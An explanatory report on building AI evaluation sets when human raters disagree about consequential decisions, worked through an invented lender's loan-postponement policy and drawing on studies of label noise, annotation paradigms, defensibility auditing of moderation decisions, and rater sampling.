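# Building evaluation sets for consequential decisions when human raters disagree

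## Why raters disagree about consequential decisions, and why the test set suffers

An evaluation set is a collection of cases with agreed answers that an organisation uses to test an AI system. Each case contains what the system would receive in use, such as a loan application with its attachments, and a reference label, which is the answer the organisation has decided to treat as correct. The people who label the cases are called raters. They seldom disagree about spelling or arithmetic. But trained raters who read the same file under the same written rules often disagree about decisions such as granting a loan or removing a post, and somebody has to decide what the test will count as correct.

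### From labels to a score

In the simplest evaluation, a tester runs the system on every case, compares each output with the reference label, and reports the share that match. This score measures agreement with the labels, so it measures the quality of the decisions only as far as the labels are good.

Suppose ten labels in a test set of 100 cases are wrong. System A decides every case correctly and scores 90%. System B decides the other 90 cases correctly but repeats the raters' ten mistakes, so it scores 100%, and a manager who chooses by score will buy it.

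Arbitrary labels do a different kind of damage. Suppose that twenty of the 100 cases have more than one reasonable answer, and that each label depended on which rater happened to get the file. No system can predict those labels, so one that is right on the other 80 will match about ten of the twenty on average and score about 90%. Two systems that do equally well on the 80 but give opposite answers on ten of the twenty will score about two and a half points apart on average, even though neither is better. If one strict rater labelled all twenty, the random error becomes a consistent bias. The system that refuses more often will then score higher every time the tester repeats the test, and engineers who tune a system against the set will be teaching it that rater's habits.

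Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller studied the simpler problem of plain mistakes in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). They estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they found that a smaller model did better than a larger one on the corrected labels, but a modest rise in the share of mislabelled images was enough to make the larger one look better. Anyone can check whether a photograph shows a dog by looking at it again, but there is no such check for a disputed loan decision.

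### What makes a decision consequential

Legislators have mostly defined consequential decisions by listing areas of life. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law on 14 May 2026, defines a consequential decision as one about a consumer that relates to providing something in a "covered domain", or to the consumer's access to it, eligibility for it, selection for it or compensation for it. The domains are education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, insurance, health care and essential government services. A decision about price or other material terms also counts if it is reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access. The law also covers a system that only makes a recommendation, if the recommendation is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome.

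The act covers lending services, and its notice provisions refer to consequential decisions about the "servicing" of credit, so it very probably applies when a lender refuses a request to postpone loan payments, although it does not name such requests. The lender would then have to give the borrower, within thirty days, a plain-language account of the decision and the system's part in it. The borrower could ask for a human review, which the lender must offer where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, and must consider the primary evidence rather than simply default to the system's output. The lender must also keep records for at least three years to demonstrate compliance. The act does not require testing a system for accuracy.

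None of this bound a lender in early December 2026, because the act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November, and described the 2024 law that the act replaced as never implemented. The draft rules of October also keep the date. It is less certain when enforcement will begin. The AI company xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026, and enforcement was still on hold in October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). According to the legal news site LawFuel, the stay extends to the new act and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction. xAI is due to file that motion within 28 days of the state finalising its rules. The state attorney general has offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies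 adapt. Crenshaw (2026) criticised this assurance as binding nobody in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce.

The European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses in *Annex III*. They include any system intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, except systems used to detect financial fraud. The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The duties include quality criteria for both training and testing data, so regulators may be able to examine the evaluation set.

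Two competent lawyers could disagree about whether postponing a payment involves "creditworthiness". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain the term as a person's ability and willingness to meet contractual obligations to pay. A lender who asks whether a hardship is temporary is asking something close to that. But the in-scope examples in *Essential Services*, the Commission's guidance page on Annex III, concern scores that support a decision to lend or to give access to a service. The nearest out-of-scope example is a system that only monitors credit exposure for internal prudential purposes after the loan has begun. A postponement fits neither description well.

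Removing a post is not a consequential decision under either text. Colorado's legislators excluded content moderation by name, and Annex III does not list it. But a platform whose reviewers disagree about posts has the same problem with its labels as a lender, and the same methods apply.

### How far professionals differ

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes the noise audit, a direct way to measure disagreement. Several professionals judge the same cases independently, and an analyst measures the spread of their answers. The analyst does not need to know the correct answer, so the method can be used when nobody can agree on one.

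One of their audits took place at an insurance company. Executives there wrote realistic descriptions of cases like those the staff handled every day. Underwriters, who set premiums, and claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, then worked through some of these cases on their own. For any two people who had judged the same case, the analysts divided the difference between the two figures by their average:

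relative difference = |x − y| ÷ ((x + y) ÷ 2)

If one underwriter asks for $9,500 and another for $16,700, they differ by $7,200, which is 55% of their $13,100 average. Measured this way, the median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters. Executives had typically expected about 10%.

The audit covered only written cases at one company, and premiums can vary by degrees. US asylum adjudication shows the same disagreement with real applicants and a yes-or-no outcome. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared grant rates among officials who decided similar claims. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. These two judges are extremes and heard different cases, so differences between the cases could explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain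 one that large among applicants of one nationality in one court.

People can disagree in at least two ways. One judge may be generally stricter than another, or two judges may be equally strict overall but rank cases differently, for example because one distrusts thin paperwork and the other distrusts vague stories. Comparing overall refusal rates reveals the first kind of disagreement but not the second.

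A person can also disagree with themselves. Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen tested this with seven experienced software professionals in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-Based Estimates of Software Development Effort* (2007). Over three months, the seven estimated how much work sixty development tasks would take, without knowing that six of the tasks came up twice. A person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average. Seven people is a small group, and effort is notoriously hard to estimate, but the tasks had not changed between estimates.

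The order of cases can also affect decisions. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue found in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016) that US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant if they had granted asylum to the previous one. This effect is far smaller than the gap between the Miami judges, but it still matters for a test set because a rater working through a long list of files is in much the same position.

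These sources of variation call for different remedies. When two raters read a rule differently, someone has to decide what the rule means, whereas when a rater was tired, the file needs a second look. With only one label per case, the tester cannot tell which of the two happened. Labels from two people can show that they disagree, but the tester needs repeat labels from the same person to see how much of the difference could come from that rater's own inconsistency. Agreement statistics help measure this once there are enough labels.

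### What each role tends to look at

The underwriters in the insurance audit all did the same job, and so did the asylum judges. But an organisation that builds an evaluation set for an AI system usually draws its raters from several departments, and their different jobs probably push them toward different answers. What follows is an inference from what each job demands, not a measured result.

In an invented example, a self-employed decorator with a broken wrist asks a lender to postpone three loan payments. The file contains a photograph of the plaster cast and an email from a client cancelling a job, but no doctor's letter and no date for returning to work. The lender's policy, the written rules that the decision is supposed to follow, allows a postponement if the hardship is documented and temporary.

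An engineer will tend to ask whether anyone could specify the right output in advance and test for it. This favours defining "documented" as a list of accepted documents. A photograph is probably not on the list, so the engineer would refuse the request. A policy specialist is more likely to start from the purpose of the rule, which is presumably to prevent defaults by borrowers who will recover. Because wrists heal and the cancelled job is real, the specialist leans towards granting the request.

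The compliance specialist, who considers legal exposure and what the lender could show a regulator or a court two years later, is harder to predict. A thin file is a reason to refuse. But if the lender accepted equally thin evidence from a salaried borrower last month, refusing the decorator may be riskier, and the same concern for records is then a reason to grant the loan.

None of the three has misread the policy. The word "documented" does not specify what kind of proof is enough, so each rater decides based on what their job has taught them to worry about. But their departments may not explain all of their disagreement. Judging by the insurance audit, two compliance specialists might differ from each other as much as either differs from the engineer, and a panel with one person per role cannot show whether a difference comes from the role or the person.

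### The lender example

The rest of this report uses one invented example, with the same numbers throughout. A lender has an AI system that reads requests to postpone loan payments and recommends granting or refusing each one. The policy is the one that applied to the decorator, which requires the hardship to be documented and temporary. Before relying on the system, the lender takes 200 past requests from its files to build an evaluation set.

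Three employees act as raters: an engineer, a policy specialist and a compliance specialist. Each labels all 200 requests "grant" or "refuse", which gives 600 labels. A request is a contested case if their independent first labels differ.

The lender's staff already decided each of the 200 requests, so those decisions would be easy to use as reference labels. But each one records one employee's judgment on one day, and a system that scored well against them might only have learned to copy whichever employee handled each request.

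## Deciding what counts as a correct answer

The lender could test for agreement with the staff's old decisions, with what the policy permits, with the best decision, or with what later proved right. The same file can get a different label under each standard, so the lender has to choose one before labelling starts.

### Four questions about one request

Suppose, still in the invented example, that the decorator's request is one of the 200 and that an employee refused it. The wrist then healed badly, the decorator could not work for a year, and the loan went into default.

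| Question put to the rater | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What does the policy permit? | Grant or refuse | The policy does not define "documented", so a photograph may or may not be enough |
| What would be the best decision? | Grant | On the facts known that day, a short postponement probably cost less than the risk of default |
| What did the lender do? | Refuse | The employee refused |
| What later proved right? | Refuse | The hardship lasted a year, so it was hardly temporary |

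Labels based on later outcomes test the system on information it could not have had, even though they look the most objective. The lender also sees only what happened after the decision it made. The decorator defaulted after a refusal, and nobody knows whether three months without payments would have prevented the default. Outcomes are more useful for checking whether the policy works.

Asking raters for the best decision invites them to depart from the policy where they think they can improve on it, and a system that scores well against their labels may break the written rules. That question would suit a committee redrafting the policy, but this lender wants to know whether the system applies the lender's current policy. It therefore asks raters what the policy permits, and accepts that for some files the policy permits either answer.

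The wording of the question matters too. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple rules, including a school meal policy and a code for dogs in an apartment building, and had online workers label 2,000 images or comments under each. For every item, twenty people saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Another twenty did not see the rule and said only whether each of three features, such as high sugar content, was present. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a person found any of the three.

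The rules depended only on those features, so the two methods should have given the same result. But the share of people whose answers implied a violation differed by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments, and by about 20 for meals and pets. The share was usually higher with the feature questions. Telling people what the features were for did not eliminate the difference.

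The experiment is a good reason for a lender to ask raters for the decision itself, rather than ask "Is there a document?" and "Is there an end date?" and calculate the decision from their answers. It does not show whether calculating the decision would make the lender too strict or too lenient, because finding a feature in the experiment counted against the item, whereas finding a document helps the borrower.

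### One standard or many views

The lender also has to tell its raters whether to apply its standard or their own. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach prescriptive labelling, in which every rater applies one standard set out in the organisation's guidelines. In the second, descriptive labelling, each rater gives their own view because the organisation wants to learn how views vary.

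They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts, with three groups of twenty people. One group answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Another answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. A control group answered the same question about criteria but had only a short definition. The table gives each group's average agreement and its Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

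| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group's result matters most for the lender. Asking people to apply a standard made no difference when the standard was a short definition, and they seem to have relied on their own opinions instead. A policy that requires hardship to be "documented and temporary" is also a short definition, so three employees told to apply it will probably rely on their own opinions too.

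Descriptive labelling suits a researcher who wants to know how opinions about hate speech vary. It needs raters from a defined population, often dozens or hundreds for each item, and three employees could not represent that population. The lender might still use it when rewriting the policy, for example by asking several hundred borrowers what evidence of hardship they think it is fair to demand.

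Prescriptive labelling suits a company that has to apply its own rules, as the lender does. When raters disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the company can act on both problems. In descriptive labelling, a disagreement may reflect a sincere view or a mistake, and there is no standard for telling which. Röttger and colleagues warn that failing to choose between the two approaches produces labels that neither capture the range of raters' opinions nor follow a rule consistently. They also concede that no guidelines cover every case, so raters still have to use some personal judgment.

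Large platforms take a strongly prescriptive approach. According to *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small language model for labelling content, frontline reviewers are mostly allowed no discretion, and policy teams try to write them "black and white codes". These codes often include instructions on when to pass a post to someone else for closer review.

### The case for keeping the disagreement

Many researchers think that forcing raters towards one answer destroys information. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked people which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms. Everyone agreed about a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about one stating that, when antibiotics were scarce, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Their disagreement was informative because the second sentence only implies that antibiotics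 treat typhus.

They also object to detailed guidelines, which in their experience remove disagreement without improving the labels. One project's guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change, so they had to record Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington based on a sentence about her getting away from it.

This objection applies less to a lender. The guidelines in that project could not change where Lewinsky was, but a lender is entitled to decide what its own policy means. If it rules that photographs are not documents, refusing the decorator becomes the correct application of the policy. But the three raters' new agreement will not show that the rule is good, and the new labels will no longer show where the old wording failed.

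In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Plank reserves "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention, and cites earlier work by Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski, who found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data. Plank recommends keeping and publishing each rater's labels, along with details such as how long a label took and how certain the rater was.

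Majority vote is the usual way to discard variation among raters. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that the resulting labels can contradict each other. If one panel finds a phrase offensive and another does not, two sentences containing that phrase get opposite labels, even though every rater was consistent. Davani et al. also trained models to predict each rater's labels separately. In seven tasks, these models did as well as or better than models trained on majority labels, and they were better at indicating which items people would dispute.

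Another objection to majority votes is political. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that they silence minority groups, particularly when people judge whether something is toxic or safe. At the lender, the outvoted person would be a colleague from another department, and the borrowers, who have the most at stake, would have no vote even if the lender kept all three labels.

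In practice, each borrower gets one answer and may ask why. Balagopalan and colleagues note that in a well-functioning legal system, a decision comes with reasons showing that it is consistent with the rules. "Two of our three raters would have refused" does not show this, and it would also be a poor plain-language account of the kind that Colorado's act will probably require.

*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes weak perspectivism, which takes account of differences between raters but still produces one label, from strong perspectivism, which keeps the whole distribution and produces no single label. The lender can keep the distribution by storing all three labels for every request, and still issue a single ruling where it needs one. How to score the system remains in dispute. Once the lender has ruled on a question, a system that contradicts the ruling is wrong. If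 the lender has not ruled and the policy supports both answers, marking either one wrong penalises the system for guessing differently from a rater.

Statistics can help in choosing between these approaches but can't settle the choice. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a diagnostic for whether the labels in a task behave as if there were one shared truth or a separate truth for each rater. If a lender found that its raters had separate truths, it would still have to decide on a single policy.

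### Whether a hard case has a right answer

Legal philosophers have long argued about whether a disputed case has a right answer before somebody decides it. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) gave the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, which falls within its core of settled meaning. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall in what Hart called the penumbra, where it is unclear whether the rule applies. Nobody can deduce the answer there, so someone must take responsibility for deciding. The decision can still be rational if it rests on a view of what the law ought to be. In a later passage that Oxford Law Blogs (2024) quotes, Hart denied that such cases have "one uniquely correct answer to be found".

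Dworkin (1978) argued in *No Right Answer?* that a legal question can have a right answer even when lawyers are deeply divided about it. Suppose a statute makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid, and two people sign a contract on a Sunday. In his view, the contract is valid if the best justification of the settled law supports its validity more strongly than its invalidity. The best justification is the one that fits more of the settled law and is better as political morality. He thought ties would be so rare in a modern legal system as to be "exotic".

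Dworkin made an exception, however, for legal systems that have few settled rules or cover only a limited range of conduct, where two theories may fit the rules equally well. This matters for company policies, because a lender's policy with two conditions and no published precedents resembles both kinds of system. Consulting the existing rules will often not be enough to choose between two readings of such a policy. Raters could still argue about which reading is fairer to borrowers, and Dworkin would expect that argument to break many of the ties.

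On Hart's view, a doctor's letter is in the core of "documented" and a photograph of a plaster cast is in the penumbra, so the reference label for the decorator's case can only record a choice made by someone with authority. Until someone makes that choice, there is nothing to score against. On Dworkin's view, the label is a claim that may be mistaken, so the raters should keep arguing and look at what earlier decisions imply. The lender can mark a case as open without choosing between these views, because doing so only means admitting that it has not yet established a single answer.

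Dworkin also separated discretion that the rules grant from discretion that exists because the rules don't cover a case, and the lender should do the same. If its policy had a rule that staff "may" postpone a payment in certain circumstances, both answers would be correct by design whenever that rule applied. The lack of a rule about photographs is more likely an oversight, which someone can fix.

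### Defensible answers on Reddit

If a policy can support more than one answer, a tester can ask whether an output is defensible, meaning that someone could derive it from the policy and the facts of the case. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, tried this at Reddit, where both work. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite audit more than 193,000 decisions in which another language model had approved or removed a post.

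The auditor receives the post, the site-wide rules, the community's own rules, its precedents and the proposed decision. It does not make a decision of its own. It writes down its reasoning, the rule it relies on, the weight of precedent, and whether the rules could also support the opposite decision. Only then does it assign a level, so that it has to commit itself to a rule before rating anything:

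- Level 1, robustly defensible: a rule directly and unambiguously authorises the decision.
- Level 2, plausibly defensible: the rules are ambiguous about the case but could reasonably support the decision.
- Level 3, indefensible: no rule authorises the decision, the post complies with the rule cited against it, or the reasoning depends on ideas that are not in the rules.

Two indices summarise the results:

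Defensibility Index = decisions at level 1 or 2 ÷ all audited decisions

Ambiguity Index = decisions where the auditor finds that the rules could also support the opposite ÷ all audited decisions

O'Herlihy and Català calculated both for a random sample of Reddit's traffic and for a "balanced" sample that deliberately included more contested cases. They compared the results with F1, a standard score that combines the share of the model's removals that moderators also made with the share of moderators' removals that the model also made. A false negative here is a post that moderators removed and the model approved.

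| | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Audited decisions | 26,902 | 19,899 |
| F1 | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| False negatives rated defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The model's F1 score is poor, but the auditor could derive more than 90% of its decisions from the rules. O'Herlihy and Català conclude that scoring the model by its agreement with moderators mostly penalizes it for following the written rules where moderators had relied on context or unwritten norms.

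The 33-point gap between the Defensibility Index and F1 is partly because F1 doesn't count posts that both the model and the moderators approved. The model and the moderators disagreed on 6,760 of the 19,899 decisions in the balanced sample, so they agreed on 66%. The Defensibility Index is only 21 points above that figure.

Some of the remaining gap is probably real, because moderators also disagree with one another. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of five years of moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities, reports that moderators disputed one case in seven.

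### Whether the auditor was too lenient

A lenient auditor would produce the same gap. If it rated a random 90% of all decisions defensible, the Defensibility Index would be 90%, and about 90% of the false negatives would be rated defensible too. The actual auditor did better than chance. In the balanced sample, it rejected 19.4% of the decisions that moderators disagreed with, compared with roughly 9% of those they agreed with. But these rates don't show whether it should have rejected 19% of the decisions moderators disagreed with or 50%.

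O'Herlihy and Català offer four arguments that the auditor measures something real, but one is mistaken. If the auditor simply preferred the model's outputs, the Defensibility Index would be high, which is what they found, but they write that it would be low. Such a preference is a practical concern because part of their work on the balanced sample used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as both moderator and auditor.

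Their check against human judgment is more relevant. They had 121 people rate how defensible thirty decisions were, and these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's. But rank correlation only measures whether people and the auditor put the cases in a similar order, so the auditor could still pass far more of them than people would. Thirty cases is also a small sample for a system that would audit hundreds of thousands.

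Human judgment may not be a reliable standard here either. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), annotators compared decisions that two models had made under the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. Agreement was low both on which decision was better (kappa 0.27) and on which model had better supported its decision (kappa 0.25). A lender that has staff check defensibility should therefore have at least two people do it independently.

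There is better evidence that the auditor responds to the rules. O'Herlihy and Català ran the auditor with three versions of r/AskReddit's rules on the same 37,286 decisions from that community, one of the largest on Reddit.

| Rules given to the auditor | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index |
|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 97.4% | 18.2% |
| Titles with short descriptions | 98.0% | 8.8% |
| Full text with examples and exceptions | 98.1% | 7.4% |

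The posts and decisions were identical, so the fall in ambiguity must have come from the text of the rules. Most of the fall came from adding short descriptions. Ambiguity fell mainly for removals, from 32.0% to 10.2%, presumably because a removal needs a rule to authorise it, while an approval only requires that no rule was broken. A lender could expect a similar effect from adding a few examples of acceptable documents to its policy. However, the Defensibility Index barely moved and was above 97% even when the auditor had only the rules' titles, so the experiment gives little evidence of how lenient the auditor is.

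In another test, O'Herlihy and Català reversed 123 decisions, and their checks caught 115 of them. This is evidence that the auditor would not accept just any decision. But the checks combined the auditor's own uncertainty with a separate check that the cited rule existed, and a reversed decision may be easier to catch than a debatable one.

A high Ambiguity Index can mean vague rules, a bad moderation model, or both. When the auditor rated a decision indefensible, it also rated the opposite decision as supportable under the rules 86–90% of the time. In those cases, the opposite decision may have been the right one. They make up roughly a third of the decisions the index counts as ambiguous in the random sample. The auditor's ratings of contested posts also often changed between repeated runs.

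O'Herlihy and Català propose allowing automatic enforcement only in communities with at least 25 audited decisions, a Defensibility Index of 90% or more and an Ambiguity Index of 15% or less. Human moderators would handle the rest. On past data from 270 communities, this rule would have let through 78.6% of decisions and reduced the indefensible share from 5.66% to 2.72%. They report this as a 64.9% reduction in risk, but those two figures give 52%. Lowering the defensibility threshold to 85% changed nothing, so the ambiguity limit accounted for most of the rule's effect.

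Nobody had used the gate in live moderation when O'Herlihy and Català wrote, and none of the audited decisions affected a real post. A lenient auditor would also make the gate lenient. They also caution that loan underwriting would need its own representation of the rules and its own precedents. The definition of a defensible answer is more useful to the lender than the percentages, because the lender can have people audit 200 requests using that definition.

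### What to write down before labelling starts

The lender should first write down the exact question: "Based on what the file contained on the day of the request, does the policy require you to grant or refuse the request? If both answers have support, choose the one you find better supported." This wording excludes later events and the old decision, and raters can use it to decide a request like the decorator's.

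It should also state what happens when the policy is silent. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) show why with a classroom rule that students cannot use AI for homework. The rule does not prohibit a student from using AI to quiz herself on the course, but it does not clearly permit it either. They therefore ask raters whether a policy permits something and whether it prohibits it, and average the two answers. A borrower who asks to halve the payments instead of postponing them would raise the same problem for the lender's raters. The lender could decide that its policy covers only postponement and leave such requests out of the set.

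The raters' first labels allow only two answers, but the final reference label needs more options, because some requests will have two defensible answers and others will have too few facts to support any. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test set for moderating posts that combine images and text, uses the labels "decidable" and "underdetermined" for a similar purpose. It excludes cases whose label depended on unresolved ambiguity in the policy, which makes the test cleaner. A lender should instead keep such cases and mark them as open, because removing them would delete the requests its staff find hardest.

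Evaluation designers also need to decide in advance whether a case can have several correct answers. Otherwise, someone who dislikes a system's score can claim that the cases it failed were ambiguous. The lender accepts two answers only if someone can show in writing how each follows from the policy and the file. It is not enough that a rater finds the case difficult. A split vote is not enough either, since one of the raters may have missed a page.

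Finally, each rule needs a named person who decides what it means. At the lender, the head of lending policy decides what "documented" and "temporary" mean, and the head of compliance interprets any rule required by law, such as treating salaried and self-employed borrowers alike. The engineers can object that a rule is impossible to test, but they cannot change it. Until the head of lending policy decides whether a photograph counts as documentation, both answers to the decorator's request remain defensible.

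## Choosing cases and raters and collecting the first labels

The lender in the invented example has settled its question and now needs to choose 200 requests from the 5,000 in its files. Most are easy, with a doctor's letter and a date for returning to work, and only about one in ten is hard like the decorator's. A random draw of 200 would therefore contain about 20 hard requests, too few to learn much from.

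### Drawing extra borderline cases

The lender therefore sorts the files before drawing from them. A clerk who will not be a rater flags the 500 requests that lack a standard document or an end date. The lender draws 100 requests at random from these 500 and another 100 from the remaining 4,500. This method, called oversampling, makes borderline requests half of the evaluation set although they are only a tenth of the files.

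An overall score on such a set will understate how well a system does on ordinary work. Weights correct this. A request's weight is the number of requests in the files that it stands for:

weight = requests in the group ÷ requests drawn from the group

Suppose the lender tries out a system that is right on 95 of the clear requests and 70 of the borderline ones.

| | Clear | Borderline |
|---|---|---|
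| Requests in the files | 4,500 | 500 |
| Requests drawn | 100 | 100 |
| Weight | 45 | 5 |
| Trial system right | 95 | 70 |

raw score = (95 + 70) ÷ 200 = 82.5%

weighted score = (95 × 45 + 70 × 5) ÷ 5,000 = 92.5%

The weighted score estimates how often the system would have been right across all 5,000 requests, while the raw score measures how it did on a set that the lender made hard on purpose. The weighted estimate holds only for that mix of requests. If a recession doubled the share of borderline requests to 20%, the same system would be right about 90% of the time.

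Oversampling borderline requests gives the lender a much more precise score on those requests and a slightly less precise overall score. With 100 borderline requests, the 95% margin of error on the system's 70% score on them is about 9 points either way, compared with about 20 points for the 20 in a random draw. The margin on the overall score is 3.9 points with oversampling and weighting, and 3.7 points with a random draw of 200.

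The clerk's flag doesn't have to be accurate. Every request in the files had a known chance of entering the set, either one in 45 or one in five, so the weighted score is right on average even if the clerk missed many hard requests. A poor flag only reduces the benefit of flagging. But if a manager hand-picks ten memorable complaints and adds them to the set, nobody can say how many requests each one represents, so the lender should list and score them separately.

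Disagreement between two models can also serve as the flag. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a paper on compressing financial language models, used it to choose between two judge models (language models that grade outputs in place of a human). The judges agreed on 91.6% of 3,000 responses. One author then labelled all 252 responses on which they disagreed and 252 of those on which they agreed. After weighting the two groups by their shares of the 3,000 responses, one judge matched the author on 91.4% of verdicts and the other on 90.0%. On the disputed responses alone, the author agreed with the better judge about three times in five. These figures imply that an unweighted count would have given roughly 77% and 67%, a gap of about ten points instead of 1.4.

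All later scores in the lender example are unweighted shares of the 200 requests in the set, not estimates for the lender's whole caseload.

### How many raters for each case

A fixed budget can buy labels from a few raters on many cases or from many raters on a few cases. Google Research tried to find the best split. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) summarises the work, and *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) gives the details.

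The researchers used a simulator instead of hiring raters. They fitted it to collections of real labels, such as 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. The simulator creates items, each with its own split of opinion, and draws several simulated human answers for each. It also draws answers for two imaginary models. Model A's answers come from the same split as the humans' answers, so it imitates them as well as any model could. Model B's answers come from a split mixed with 10% to 40% noise. Model A is therefore better by construction, and a good test should show that it is.

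The researchers varied the total number of labels from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. They counted a design as reliable if the difference between the models reached p < 0.05, meaning that two equally good models would produce a gap that large in fewer than one test in twenty.

The best split between items and raters depended on how the tester scored the models. Accuracy compares the model's most common answer with the humans' most common answer, and for this score extra items helped more than extra raters. Total variation adds up the differences between the share of humans and the share of model responses giving each answer. If 60% of people call a comment toxic and the model does so 90% of the time, they match under accuracy, but under total variation they differ by 0.3 on "toxic" and 0.3 on "not toxic". Total variation needed more raters per item.

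For every dataset, a budget of 1,000 labels or fewer was enough for at least one score, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always used more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters are often too few. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) finds that even five to ten are not enough for many common scores.

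At ten raters per request, the lender's 600 labels would cover only 60 requests. That would be a poor use of the labels, because the lender wants one answer per request under one policy and has little need for the full range of opinion. Accuracy is a more suitable measure for that purpose, and measuring it well depends more on having many cases than on having many raters per case.

But the simulation cannot show how well a fixed panel of three will work for the lender. It draws each answer afresh from the item's split, so no simulated rater is consistently strict across items, whereas the lender's raters are three particular people with habits. Homan (2026) criticizes real test sets for the same gap. They usually have three to five ratings per item and no lasting rater identifiers, and without those identifiers nobody can model how individuals vary. Identifiers are easy to add, so the lender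 gives each rater a code and stores it with every label.

Three raters will also miss some disputes. Suppose 80% of the lender's qualified staff would refuse a request and 20% would grant it. The chance that three of them, picked at random, all give the same answer is

0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52

If staff would split 80–20 on a request, three raters would all agree about half the time. Even if staff were evenly split, three raters would agree a quarter of the time. With ten raters, the 80–20 request would look unanimous only 11% of the time. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained on a dataset with 100 judgments per item. The models needed about ten annotators per item to learn roughly how answers divide, but 20 to 50 to identify which items people dispute. The lender should expect that other colleagues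 would have contested some of its unanimous requests.

Extra raters make an average more reliable. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators graded answers from 0 to 4. The reliability of one annotator's grade was 0.571 and that of the panel's mean grade was 0.802, on two related scales where 1 is perfect. This is a good reason to use a panel for grades, but averaging helps less with decisions. If two raters would refuse a loan and one would grant it, the lender still has to either grant or refuse it. Averaging also can't establish whether a photograph is a document.

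### When raters share only some of the cases

Each of the lender's three raters labels all 200 requests, so any two can be compared on the whole set. Larger projects usually divide the cases among raters and give only some cases to two people. The share of cases that both people label is called their overlap.

Comparisons between two raters are unreliable when they label few of the same cases. In a set of 1,000 cases, 5% overlap gives them 50 shared cases. If they agree on 80% of these, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. With 25% overlap, they share 250 cases and the margin falls to about 5 points.

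SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (September 2026) examines how this affects testers who check judge models against human labels. At 5% overlap, a tester can make the wrong decision about deploying a judge 25% of the time. The tester can also pick the wrong judge as the best of ten 65% of the time, which is still better than the 90% error rate of picking at random. The paper recommends about 25% overlap, unless a judge is close to the pass mark, and choosing the shared cases from informative groups instead of at random. This can halve the number of good judges that a tester wrongly rejects.

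SnipVote is a digest with AI-written summaries, and its two sentences on the study don't explain how the researchers produced these rates, so the rates are better as a warning than as planning figures. But the recommended overlap is close to the one in a 2026 test of advice from language models, whose two authors both scored all 4,134 responses. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* recommends an overlap of at least 20% for anyone who extends the work with crowdsourced raters. If the lender later expands its set to 2,000 requests, it could have all three raters label 500 of them and take more of those from the borderline group.

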